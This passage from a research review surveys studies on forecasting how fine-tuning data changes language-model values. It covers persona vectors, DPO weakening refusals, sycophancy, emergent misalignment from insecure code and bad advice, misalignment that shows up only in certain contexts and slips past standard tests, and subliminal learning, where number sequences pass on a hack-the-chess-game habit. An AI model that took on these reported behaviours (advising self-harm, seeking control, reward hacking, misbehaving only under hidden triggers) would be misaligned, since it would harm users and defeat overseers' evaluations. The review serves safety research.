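The forecast compares each training response $y_i$ with the response $\hat y_i$ that the model already gives to the same prompt $x_i$. If $a$ stands for the average activations over a response, the forecast shift is

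$$\hat s=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(a(x_i,y_i)-a(x_i,\hat y_i)\big)\cdot\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}.$$

This is the projection difference that Kowal and colleagues used to rank single examples, averaged over the whole data set. With DPO data, researchers usually subtract the rejected response instead.

Suppose activations consist of only two numbers. They average (5, 2) on flattering answers and (2, −2) on frank ones, so the difference $v$ is (3, 4). Its length is 5, and dividing by that gives (0.6, 0.8). The two training responses in a data set have activations (4, 3) and (1, 2). Their projections are $0.6\times4+0.8\times3=4.8$ and $0.6\times1+0.8\times2=2.2$. The model's own responses to the same prompts have activations (3, 2) and (2, −1), which project to 3.4 and 0.4. The differences are 1.4 and 1.8, so the forecast shift is their average, 1.6, and flattery should rise.

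Nothing in the calculation converts the 1.6 into percentage points. *Where do LLM values come from* describes two ways to handle this. One, used by Chen, Arditi and colleagues, is to compare many data sets along one trait's direction, which requires training the model on some known data sets before forecasting the effect of a new one. The other is to compare many traits for one data set and forecast only which will rise the most. This requires no training runs, but it assumes that a shift of 1.6 toward flattery means as much as a shift of 1.6 toward honesty.

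Both versions need the direction to exist before the training in question, and it seems to exist very early. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) extracted vectors for four traits at 17 points in the pretraining of Olmo 3 7B. Usable vectors appeared after about 0.22% of pretraining, and vectors from early checkpoints could still steer the fully post-trained model. The vectors kept changing, though, and the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones (1 means the same direction). The vector for humor had barely begun to work by the end of pretraining.

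This kind of forecast requires a direction that can push a model toward a trait, but finding one doesn't show that the forecast works. To test the forecast, researchers have to train the model and compare the result with what was predicted. They have mostly done this with fine-tuning data, not with pretraining text such as the stories about AI in *Alignment Pretraining*.

### Olmo 3's values and its refusals

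Sun and colleagues compared many values for one data set. Their test has 43,960 requests, each putting two of 265 values in tension. A judge model rates how strongly the response favors each one, and a statistical method like those used to rank chess players turns the ratings into a score for every value. In Olmo 3 7B, safety-related values rose during SFT and fell during DPO. The final reinforcement learning stage changed little.

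The forecasts for the DPO stage involved no training. They came from averaging the difference in activations between preferred and rejected responses, then projecting it onto the direction for each value. Their rank correlation with the real changes was 0.741, which means they accounted for 55% of the variance in the ranks.

But most of the change during DPO came from the model refusing less. For some values in the test, such as respect for intellectual property, the response that favors the value most is usually a refusal, so anything that makes a model refuse less will lower its scores on all of these values.

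A simple case shows how much this can inflate a correlation. Suppose that half of the values depend on refusing, and that their changes in training all rank below those of the other half. Someone who knew only that refusals would become rarer could rank the first half below the second and tie the values within each half. That forecast would have a rank correlation of 0.87 with the real changes. It makes only one yes-or-no prediction, about refusals, though the correlation could be mistaken for 265 successful predictions. That prediction is still useful, since a developer would want to know that a data set will weaken refusals.

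To reduce the problem, the researchers wrote a new version of the test using requests that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not refuse. Value changes still partly followed the old pattern, but less closely. On other models and data sets, the method's forecasts were mostly better than chance. Activations gave better forecasts for DPO, while text embeddings (numerical summaries of a text's meaning from a separate model) gave better forecasts for SFT, except on narrow data. Training on one data set of buggy code lowered some safety-related values. The embeddings did not predict this because they captured only the ordinary programming questions, but the activations gave a moderately good forecast.

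In one failure, the training set consisted of preference pairs about harmlessness. The preferred responses were safer than the rejected ones, so the method forecast a safer model, but the trained model was less safe. On a safety scale from 0 to 10, the rejected response might score 2, the preferred one 4 and the model's own response 8. Both responses in the pair are then less safe than what the model would have written, and DPO can pull the model down toward them.

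The model's starting point mattered in another way. When the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected responses in a sample of Olmo's DPO data, the forecast changed sign but not size. In actual training, the swapped data made the model refuse more, and this change was larger and easier to predict than the effect of the original sample. Apparently, Olmo's existing tendency to refuse is easier to strengthen than to weaken.

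The method also ranks changes without estimating their size, so it could not have predicted that some of the fine-tuned models would become openly misaligned. *Where do LLM values come from* calls the results on how well post-training data can predict value changes "somewhat inconclusive" and suggests that the approximations may be too simple.

### Forecasts without a list of values

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) studied the same preference data as Sun's team, but without choosing in advance which values to look for. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into features, each of which tends to respond to one kind of content, such as bullet points or refusals. They grouped features that occur together and measured how much more active each group was on preferred responses than on rejected ones. Then they trained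 a version of Llama 3.1 8B on the data and compared its responses before and after.

The forecasts explained 90% of the variance in the actual changes for features measured across the whole data set, and 58% for features tied to a particular kind of prompt. Many of these prompt types made up only about 0.1% of the data, which left the model little to learn from. The forecasts included weaker safeguards, and the trained model did score lower on a test of refusing unsafe requests. They also included odder habits, such as adding links to answers on sensitive topics and going along with users' speculative physics.

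The 90% is much better than anything reported for values, but it measures something easier to predict. Many of the features concern formatting and tone, which preference data push repeatedly in the same direction. The researchers also tested the model on prompts from the training data, so the habits did not have to carry over to new situations. The forecast about refusals is probably the most important result, because Sun's team found the same weakening in a different model, which makes it unlikely to be specific to Olmo.

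### Where does sycophancy come from?

Many researchers blame sycophancy on preference training, since people often prefer responses that agree with them. Yang, Zehr and colleagues checked this in *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), using three model families whose developers released checkpoints from every training stage. They tested whether models abandon correct answers when the user objects, side with the user's stated opinions, and give overly validating advice.

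In all nine combinations of family and test, the sycophancy score after SFT was at least 92% of the score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine, by an average of 4.2 points. This is good evidence that most of the sycophancy in these models was present before preference training. Human preferences could still be part of the cause, because much of the SFT data was written by other models that had already gone through preference training.

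The team also scored the training data along a sycophancy direction, using the average over all the training data as the baseline instead of the model's own responses. SFT and preference data had similar average scores. But the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples, and the four highest-scoring data sets in each family were all SFT data.

These scores are weaker evidence than the tests. Preference training raised sycophancy in four of nine cases, but a simple forecast from the scores would have predicted a rise in all nine, because preferred responses lay farther along the direction than rejected ones in all three families. A single direction also can't forecast three tests whose results change in different ways. Between the base model and the end of SFT, siding with the user's opinions and validating advice both rose in every family, while abandoning correct answers became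 less common. The highest-scoring data sets contained many named characters and words like "glad" and "fun", so the direction may partly measure cheerfulness.

The largest late increase came from reinforcement learning. Olmo 3's final stage rewards answers that a program can check, yet it raised agreement with users' opinions by 11.7 points. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe how a reward can change a trait it does not target. Let $s$ be the amount of the trait in a response, and let $\omega$ be the response's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The average level of the trait then changes by

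$$\Delta T=\operatorname{Cov}(\omega,s),$$

which biologists know as part of the Price equation for natural selection. If half of a model's responses agree with the user, and a step makes each of those 10% more likely and each of the others 10% less likely, agreement rises from 50% to 55%. The covariance is 0.05, the same 5 points.

Soubki and colleagues trained a 500-million-parameter model on multiple-choice arithmetic, with a hint from the user in each prompt. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. When the training hints were right at least half the time, the trained model followed almost every wrong hint in the test, and the equation tracked this change closely. But $\omega$ is known only after the step, so the equation can explain a change but not forecast it. In this experiment, the accuracy of the hints would have been a more useful warning, because a developer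 can measure it before training.

### How training on one value changes others

Developers often choose data to teach a particular value, such as honesty, and want to know what else the training will change. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, using 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for its models. They fine-tuned four base models on 49 of the values, one at a time, in separate DPO and SFT runs. They then measured all 66 values with 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommend different actions.

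Each effect's score is based on how much of the remaining gap it closed. If a model acts on honesty in 60% of the relevant scenarios before training on kindness and in 80% afterward, it has closed half of the gap to 100%, for a score of 0.5. If the rate instead drops to 30%, it has fallen by half, for a score of −0.5. Each combination of model and training method gives a table of scores for 49 trained values by 66 tested ones.

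The forecast for each pair of values is the similarity between their directions. The researchers computed these directions from general examples that the base model wrote, without using the fine-tuning data. The best methods based on activations reached a rank correlation of 0.45 with the real effects. The similarity between written descriptions of the values reached only 0.05, so values with similar descriptions were hardly more likely to rise together than other values.

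Similarity between two values is the same in both directions, so a forecast based on it can't capture training effects that differ by direction. For example, training on kindness might raise honesty by 0.3 while training on honesty raises kindness by only 0.1. Liu and colleagues estimate that a forecast with this limitation could reach a correlation of at most 0.89, which corresponds to 79% of the variance in the ranks. The activations explain about 20% of the variance, roughly a quarter of that maximum.

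The 0.89 comes from comparing each table with a symmetrical version of itself. Any random errors in the table affect both sides, so 0.89 is not a noise ceiling. The true limit is probably lower, which would make 0.45 a somewhat better result than it looks. The 0.89 also overstates how symmetrical the effects are. If the symmetrical version averages each effect with its mirror image, even a table of unrelated random numbers would score about 0.71.

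The team also trained 64 copies of one model, each on a different set of six values. They then inserted a response that went against those values and checked whether the model returned to them. Models returned to their values more often when the directions for those values were more alike, with a rank correlation of 0.43.

Some side effects of training a model for a value follow familiar associations. Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, selected preference pairs for 15 single values and trained eight models on each selection. Models trained for creativity talked more about innovation, and those trained for justice talked more about fairness. Other side effects are harder to guess. Training for each value made the models more validating, and models trained for creativity refused fewer harmful requests than those trained for violence or deception.

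The amount of training data was also a poor predictor of how often a value appeared. Justice had 3,590 training pairs and appeared in about 50% of responses, while curiosity had 15,758 pairs and appeared in 14%. The test prompts were about political issues, where justice is likely to come up anyway. More importantly, these results combine training with a system prompt that asks for the value. In models that had already been through post-training, the training alone raised the average value's frequency only from about 3% to 4%, so most of the side effects in those models may come from the prompt rather than the data.

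### Simple forecasts are hard to beat

In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) compared many kinds of forecast on the same task. They fine-tuned three models to show one of 24 traits, using 50 example responses for each trait, and measured the side effects on the other 23. The table shows how well each forecast matched the side effects.

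| Basis of the forecast | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other two models | 0.71 |
| A system prompt asking the same model to show the trait | 0.58 |
| The average side effect of fine-tuning on other traits | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning on the same trait and model | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5's predictions | 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning on neutral data | 0.34 |
| Correlations between traits in people | 0.32 |
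| The model's predictions about itself | 0.24 |
| The side effect in the opposite direction | 0.18 |

The third row poses the biggest problem for claims that changes in values can be forecast. Its predictions are based only on the assumption that fine-tuning has the same side effects, which the researchers call drift, whatever trait the data teach. In one model, Qwen3.5 9B, drift closely matched the difference between the model and its base version, as if almost any fine-tuning partly undid its post-training. A method could reach a respectable correlation by picking up drift alone, so drift is the baseline that forecasts of values need to beat. The 0.45 from Liu's team comes from different values, models and scoring, so the two figures don't show which forecast is better.

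The best forecast explains about half of the variance in the ranks, but it requires training other models. Among the forecasts that need no training, the system prompt did best. Claude Opus 5.5 did much worse even though it could read the test questions, which suggests that the side effects are hard to infer from what the traits mean. In all three models, for example, training for cooperation increased compliance with harmful requests, and training a model to claim sentience strengthened its drive for self-preservation. Hunter and colleagues ran each condition with a single seed, so an unknown share of the unexplained variance is noise.

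Neutral training can also shift narrow preferences. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), the probability that a model named a particular animal rose and fell irregularly during fine-tuning on data with no intended preference. Animals that the model already named often fluctuated the most, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.87 in two settings. A small forecast change in a common preference is therefore hard to interpret without a neutral run for comparison.

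### Imitating training by shifting activations

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, try to forecast the rate of a behavior, not just a ranking. They call this task Data2Behavior. Their method requires no training. It averages a model's activations at the last token of each training example, then adds a multiple $\alpha$ of that average to the activations while the model answers test questions. For Qwen3 14B, this took about 450 seconds of computing time, compared with 1,700 to 2,500 seconds for the fine-tuning it was meant to predict.

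They tested it on data that shift a model's favorite animal, place or leader without visibly mentioning the target, an example of subliminal learning. The table shows how often Qwen3 14B named each target.

| Target | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

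The forecasts for pandas and the UK were close, but the average error across all four forecasts was about 41 points. Forecasting a rise of 10 points for everything would have given an average error of 43, and forecasting no change would have given 46. All four forecasts were rises of between 7 and 13 points, while the real changes ranged from a rise of 89 points to a fall of 72. With a larger model, Qwen2.5 32B, the forecast for pandas was 23.2% and the real figure was 63.4%.

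The choice of $\alpha$ is another problem. Wang and colleagues tried values from 0 to 8 and reported the best result, which seems to mean the highest rate. In one safety test, $\alpha=1$ gave a forecast of 43.3% unsafe responses and $\alpha=2$ gave 47.3%. They reported 47.3%, although the trained model's rate was 41.9%. Since $\alpha=0$ leaves the model unchanged, a forecast chosen this way can never be lower than the starting rate, so the method could not have predicted the fall for New York. Larger values don't fix the Reagan forecast either, because the model began to produce nonsense at $\alpha=3$.

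The safety tests covered four data sets, two of ordinary instructions and two of code. All four made the model less safe, as forecast. But the method rated both instruction sets as riskier than both code sets, and the code sets actually reduced safety more. The differences were only a few points, so neither the predicted nor the observed order is strong evidence of which data sets are riskier.

New York also shows why drift matters. After fine-tuning on ordinary data with no hidden preference, the model named the city only 0.8% of the time, so nearly all of the fall came from fine-tuning itself. Fine-tuning on data with a hidden preference for New York left the rate 2.6 points higher than in that neutral run.

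## Why can narrow training data change behavior broadly?

Fine-tuning can have side effects much larger than drift. One example is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o only on insecure code. In answers to unrelated questions, the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence to make money quickly and argued for wiping out humanity.

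### The insecure-code experiment

The training set had 6,000 requests for help with Python, each answered with code containing a security hole that the user had not asked for and the answer did not mention. The team also built two control sets. One answered the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither control set made models broadly misaligned in the original tests, so the insecure code alone was not enough to cause broad misalignment.

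The size of the effect depended on the questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, gives the original rates as 20% misaligned answers on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions that the team had fixed in advance. The original researchers found the effect by accident, according to Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*.

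*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and extended it to bad advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, and none of the matching sets of right answers did. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than absurdly wrong advice. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also produced the effect.

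Insecure code has much weaker effects on some other models. When Nadaf fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, 1.8% to 5.2% of its answers were misaligned after training on the insecure code, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the same code with an educational purpose. The original difference between the two data sets disappeared or even reversed.

Later experiments showed that narrow training data can change behavior broadly even when the data is harmless, an effect Betley and colleagues call "weird generalization". *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a model that learned to use archaic bird names and then stated that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late 19th century. Another data set had 90 personal questions with harmless answers, such as naming Wagner as a favorite composer, that together matched Hitler's biography.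 The answers shared an unusual format, and the researchers mixed them with 3,000 ordinary examples. After training, GPT-4.1 behaved normally unless a prompt asked for that format, in which case it gave its name as Hitler about 31% of the time.

### A familiar character or an easier solution?

Marks and colleagues argue that a model learns to imitate characters in pretraining, and that fine-tuning on an answer makes the assistant more like the sort of character who would give it. Someone who slips security holes into code is more likely than most people to be malicious, so fine-tuning on such code makes the assistant more malicious in general.

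A toy calculation shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose the model starts with a 1% probability that the assistant is malicious. A malicious assistant adds an unrequested security hole half the time, and an honest one does so by mistake 5% of the time. Each insecure answer multiplies the odds of malice by ten, so the probability rises to 9% after one example, 50% after two and 91% after three. If the user asked for insecure code, both characters would supply it equally often and the odds would not change, which fits the original control result. Training doesn't perform this calculation, but under this account its effect is similar.

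A second explanation is that a broad change in behavior may be easier to learn than a narrow one. To learn only the narrow change, a model must change its answers about code and keep all its other answers the same. The training set contains only questions about code, so training doesn't penalize the model for changing its other answers too. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which the general solution was easier to reach than the narrow one, by measures of efficiency and stability.

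Zhang and colleagues also looked for a narrow solution by fine-tuning one model on risky financial advice with many learning-rate schedules. They wanted a run that learned the advice at least as well as another run but misbehaved less elsewhere. On sets of 200 or more questions, the largest such difference in misbehavior was only about 4 points on a 100-point scale. A narrow solution might still exist, but they did not find one by varying the schedule.

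The two explanations are compatible, because a character the model has already learned could make the broad solution easy. Much of the evidence therefore supports both. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find features that became more active in GPT-4o after fine-tuning on bad advice. The most important one is normally active on quotations from morally dubious characters, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

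Nadaf identified a small set of directions before any harmful fine-tuning. To find them, Nadaf compared the model's activations on the same text when a system prompt described the speaker as reckless and when it described the speaker as careful. Blocking these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced the misalignment rate from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random ones had no effect. However, blocking the identified directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behavior, so the experiment doesn't show that they affect only the broad change.

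It is less clear that stories about villains supply the character. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for the text most closely connected to persona features in four open models. They found stories of villains and domination, but fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning on questions and answers generated from the same content did, so the form of the text mattered even when its content was villainous.

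### Do the fine-tuned models share a mechanism?

If every harmful data set strengthened the same character, the resulting models should change in similar ways internally. Earlier work found this similarity among models fine-tuned on different bad advice. The directions separating misaligned from aligned answers in these models mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8 with one another.

In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked for components that misaligned models share. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on medical, financial and sports advice, then ranked each resulting model's attention heads, which move information between positions in a text. Three of the 368 heads ranked in the top five for all three models. Replacing the output of each model's top five heads with the original model's output lowered the misalignment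 rate from 39% to 23% for medicine, from 51% to 13% for finance and from 42% to 11% for sports. Replacing random heads in the same layers made little difference. The test used only nine prompts, but the reductions for finance and sports are too large to be sampling error.

All three data sets consist of advice, though, and Li and colleagues found that the similarity doesn't hold for other kinds of data. In a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, the directions for medical and financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, but those for medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of only −0.04. Removing the medical-advice direction from the model trained on medical advice cut its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction raised them to 15.3%. A single "misalignment direction" therefore can't explain all the results, and a developer who monitored only the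 direction for bad advice could miss the effect of insecure code.

Li and colleagues also reject the idea that the model adopts a general evil persona. Their fine-tuned models misbehaved most on prompts whose activations were close to those of the training prompts, with an average rank correlation of −0.75 between this distance and evil behavior. When they used a system prompt to make the original models evil, the average was −0.08. But the four models' correlations ranged from −0.66 to +0.69, and in Olmo, the evil prompt gave about the same pattern as fine-tuning. This is good evidence against a complete switch of character, but it is consistent with a character that appears more strongly in some contexts than others.

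### What predicts the size of the effect?

How well the model has learned the harmful data is one of the best predictors of misalignment. In most of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, misalignment rose as training loss fell. Across the learning schedules for financial advice, final loss had a correlation of 0.83 with alignment scores on 24 standard questions, accounting for about 70% of the variance. The learning rate affects how far the loss falls, so when two data sets are compared at the same learning rate, one may look more harmful only because the model learns it faster.

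Where bad behavior spreads depends more on the kind of request than on the subject. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, fine-tuned models on each combination of three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarizing). Training on bad medical tutoring affected tutoring in other subjects more than it affected other medical tasks. Li and colleagues also found that form matters. When the content was the same, training data written as code caused an average of 52.5% less misalignment than data written as requests for advice.

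Diluting the bad data usually weakens the effect. Wang and colleagues saw mild misalignment once 25% of the health examples were wrong, but with code it appeared only once 75% of the examples were insecure. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), half of every fine-tuning set was ordinary chat, and only one of the six models trained on bad advice became clearly misaligned, with a misalignment rate of 18%.

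Even harmless data can cause some broad misalignment. Zhang and colleagues trained models on chemistry answers from an online forum, and both the most upvoted and the most downvoted answers had this effect, though the downvoted ones caused more misalignment. Part of the effect may therefore come from the loss of earlier safety training, which has little to do with the character that the new data suggest.

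The effect of training data depends heavily on the starting model. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on the same 13 data sets and measured eight kinds of misbehavior on questions outside each data set's subject. As in the tests of how training on one value changes others, a score of 0.5 means a behavior rose half the distance from its starting rate to 100%. The table shows averages over the data sets, with three of the eight behaviors listed separately.

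| Model | All behaviors | Deception | Sycophancy | Dangerous content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.08 | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
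| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The effect of the same fine-tuning data therefore ranged from almost nothing to more than half of the possible increase, with no clear relation to model size. The extreme results may not entirely reflect changes in values. Ministral also lost almost 7 points on tests of ability, which could account for some of its wrong answers. Qwen3.8 has an unusual architecture, and the fine-tuning method left a major component of most of its layers unchanged.

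### The same rate can hide different misbehavior

Most studies measure emergent misalignment with a single number, the share of misaligned answers to the original eight questions. Domingues and colleagues calculated this share for all 104 of their fine-tuned models and found that it correlated well with the average shift across the eight behaviors (rank correlation 0.84).

The rate was much less useful for identifying which behaviors had changed. Among 1,317 pairs of models with identical rates, the median difference on the behavior where the two models differed most was 0.28. The rate explained 79% of the variance in hostility toward humans but only 28% of the variance in deception. On average, models trained on insecure code scored zero on the eight questions, although their discrimination score had risen by 0.18.

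About half of the 104 models must share the same rate, probably zero, to produce so many identical pairs. The comparison therefore mainly shows that a clean result on the eight questions rules out little. The researchers trained each combination only once, so some of the differences in profile could come from the random seed. Their noise estimate of 0.07 accounts only for the choice of test questions.

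Wang and colleagues had seen similar differences in GPT-4o. Models trained on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful recommendations. A developer who forecast only the overall rate would not know which of these problems to prepare for.

### Misbehavior that depends on context

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) showed in *Conditional misalignment* that mixing in harmless data can leave misalignment in place even when the model passes standard tests. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but when the researchers changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

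They then mixed insecure code with helpful, harmless conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o's misalignment rate on the standard questions stayed below 0.4%. But when a system prompt asked for answers in the form of a Python string, the rate was 25%, and it was still 22.3% when only 20% of the examples were insecure code. GPT-4.1 showed the same pattern, with rates of 43.3% and 31.2% under the coding prompt.

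Further training on harmless data worked better. After 10,000 examples of good conversation, GPT-4o's rate under the coding prompt fell to 0.41%, still about ten times the rate without the prompt.

Such effects make a single average rate a poor target for a forecast. If a share $q_c$ of a model's use happens in context $c$, and it misbehaves there at rate $r_c$, its average rate is

$$R=\sum_c q_c r_c.$$

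A model that misbehaves 22% of the time in contexts resembling code, and never elsewhere, would misbehave about 0.2% of the time overall if 1% of its use resembled code, and 11% if half did. The model and its training data are the same in both cases, so predicting the average from the data also requires a forecast of how people will use the model. A test without prompts resembling code would measure a rate of zero, however many questions it included.

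Forecasting each context separately would work only for contexts that someone has thought of. Adding more bad data can also have irregular effects. Under the coding prompt, GPT-4o's average rate rose steadily with the share of insecure code, but the rate on some questions peaked at an intermediate share and then fell. To check this, Dubiński and colleagues trained six models at each of three shares, and found that the difference between peak and trough was larger than the variation between seeds. For those questions, a curve fitted to the average would have predicted a rise after the peak, when the rate actually fell.

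### Are the effects regular once researchers know about them?

Some researchers reply that emergent misalignment only looked mysterious because nobody had measured it systematically. The best support comes from Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, who fine-tuned five models on unsafe or sycophantic answers in one subject and tested them on others. They varied the learning rate, the amount of data and several other settings. If $p_{\text{in}}$ is the rate of the behavior in the training subject and $p_{\text{out}}$ the rate in another, the results lay close to

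$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}})=\alpha+\beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}}).$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve: 16%, 50% and 84% become about −1, 0 and 1. If $\alpha=-0.5$ and $\beta=0.8$, a model that gives unsafe answers to 50% of medical questions should also give them to 31% of questions about home repairs. If the medical rate is 84%, the predicted rate for home repairs is 62%.

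For each pair of subjects, one line fitted all five models well. To test it as a forecast, the researchers fitted the line on four models and predicted the fifth. The predictions explained a median of 94% of the variance for sycophancy and 67% for unsafe answers. This is far better than most forecasts of values, but the method requires measuring some of the model's behavior after training. It can save a developer from testing every subject, but it can't screen a data set before training.

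How far a behavior spreads also depends on how the model is trained. Unsafe behavior spread less to other subjects when training updated only the last three layers instead of the first three, even when the models had learned the behavior equally well in the training subject. This shows that narrower solutions exist, although changing the learning schedule did not produce them. For sycophancy, the choice of layers made almost no difference.

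Li and colleagues' distance measure comes closer to a true forecast, because it uses only the original model and the training prompts. Across 12 combinations of model and data, it had an average rank correlation of −0.73 with how evil the answers were after training. But Li and colleagues averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at a time and reported the best layer for each model, both of which make the correlation stronger. Zhang and colleagues predicted scores for individual questions from the activations before fine-tuning. Their predictor explained 20% to 50% of the variance, but they had to fit it to scores from the fine-tuned model.

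Distance also fails to predict the effects of small changes to a prompt. Li and colleagues added random tokens to the end of the eight standard questions, which left the meaning intact, but the average evil score varied by 50 to 75 points out of 100. Distance had almost no correlation with these changes. A direction fitted to the trained model's answers on other prompts had a correlation of 0.53 to 0.75, but this again required training the model first.

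Whether a behavior will stay in the context where it was trained is also partly predictable. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained two models to show four behaviors, such as constantly mentioning goblins, under 15 system prompts. Before training, they measured how far each prompt moved the model's activations from their usual state. The farther a prompt moved them, the more the behavior stayed confined to that prompt, with correlations of 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other (52% and 35% of the variance). When the researchers first trained a model to respond to an unusual prompt as it normally would, behaviors learned under that prompt spread more widely, so the relationship is probably causal.

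The reply is therefore partly right, but most of these regularities come from training sets in which every example shows the unwanted behavior. Developers are more likely to have a little bad data mixed into a lot of good data, and Dubiński and colleagues found that standard tests fail in that case. Internal measurements may help. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. Measuring the feature could warn a developer to look more closely at a trained model, but it would not identify the prompts on which the model misbehaves.

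## What does a description of the data leave out?

Anyone reading insecure code or bad medical advice could guess that training on it is risky, but some data sets have no visible sign of risk. Two such data sets can look alike to a careful reader and still produce models with different dispositions, because the reader's description omits something that matters in training.

### Number sequences that carry a preference

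Cloud and colleagues discovered the best-known example in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They gave a teacher model a system prompt with an instruction to love owls, then had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything besides a list of numbers and trained a student model on the rest. The student started from the same base model but never received the system prompt. After training, it often named the owl as its favorite animal.

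How often this happens depends heavily on the training method. Many developers fine-tune with LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on. The add-on's rank limits the number of directions in which it can change each weight matrix. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher. With a rank of 1, the student named cats as its favorite animal 87% of the time. When they trained all the weights on the same data instead, the figure was 3%. They report each method at the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer, so 87% is a best case.

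A few months earlier, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, had concluded from similar results that the effect depends on LoRA. That now looks wrong, since Feng and colleagues got strong transfer without LoRA using 500,000 sequences. But Nief and colleagues also found that the effect is fragile, and nobody has shown otherwise. They trained a student on numbers from a teacher that favored wolves, using Qwen's default system prompt, which gives the model's name and maker. The student named wolves in 50.4% of answers under the same prompt and 12.9% with an empty one, compared with 8.9% before training. Replacing Qwen's name and maker with ChatGPT's, in both training and testing, raised the rate to 95.7%.

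They also found that the random seed used to generate the numbers mattered much more than the seed used in training. Two sets of numbers that the same teacher wrote under the same instructions can therefore differ in how much of the preference they pass on, even though no summary of their contents would distinguish them.

The effect extends beyond favorite animals. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) steered a teacher to cheat in a chess environment where a model can win only by hacking the game. Students trained on the teacher's number sequences tried to hack in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students of teachers that were not steered to cheat. In another experiment, the teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its students, again trained only on numbers, answered in French for 23.5%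 of such prompts and never for prompts with men's names.

At each position in the numbers, these students trained to match the probabilities the teacher gave to its 32 most likely tokens, which carry far more information than the one token it chose. With ordinary text from the teacher, the French habit still transferred, but it took 4.5 million sequences instead of 90,000.

### Why the student has to resemble the teacher

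Subliminal learning through numbers is strongest when teacher and student share a base model. Dubiński and colleagues trained a Qwen teacher to count letters, then trained students on its answers to unrelated instructions. A Qwen student's counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8%. A student from Nvidia's Nemotron family scored 9.5%, about the same as the 9.3% of a control trained on an ordinary Qwen model's answers. Training the Nemotron model directly on counting raised its accuracy to 80.9%, so it was able to learn the task.

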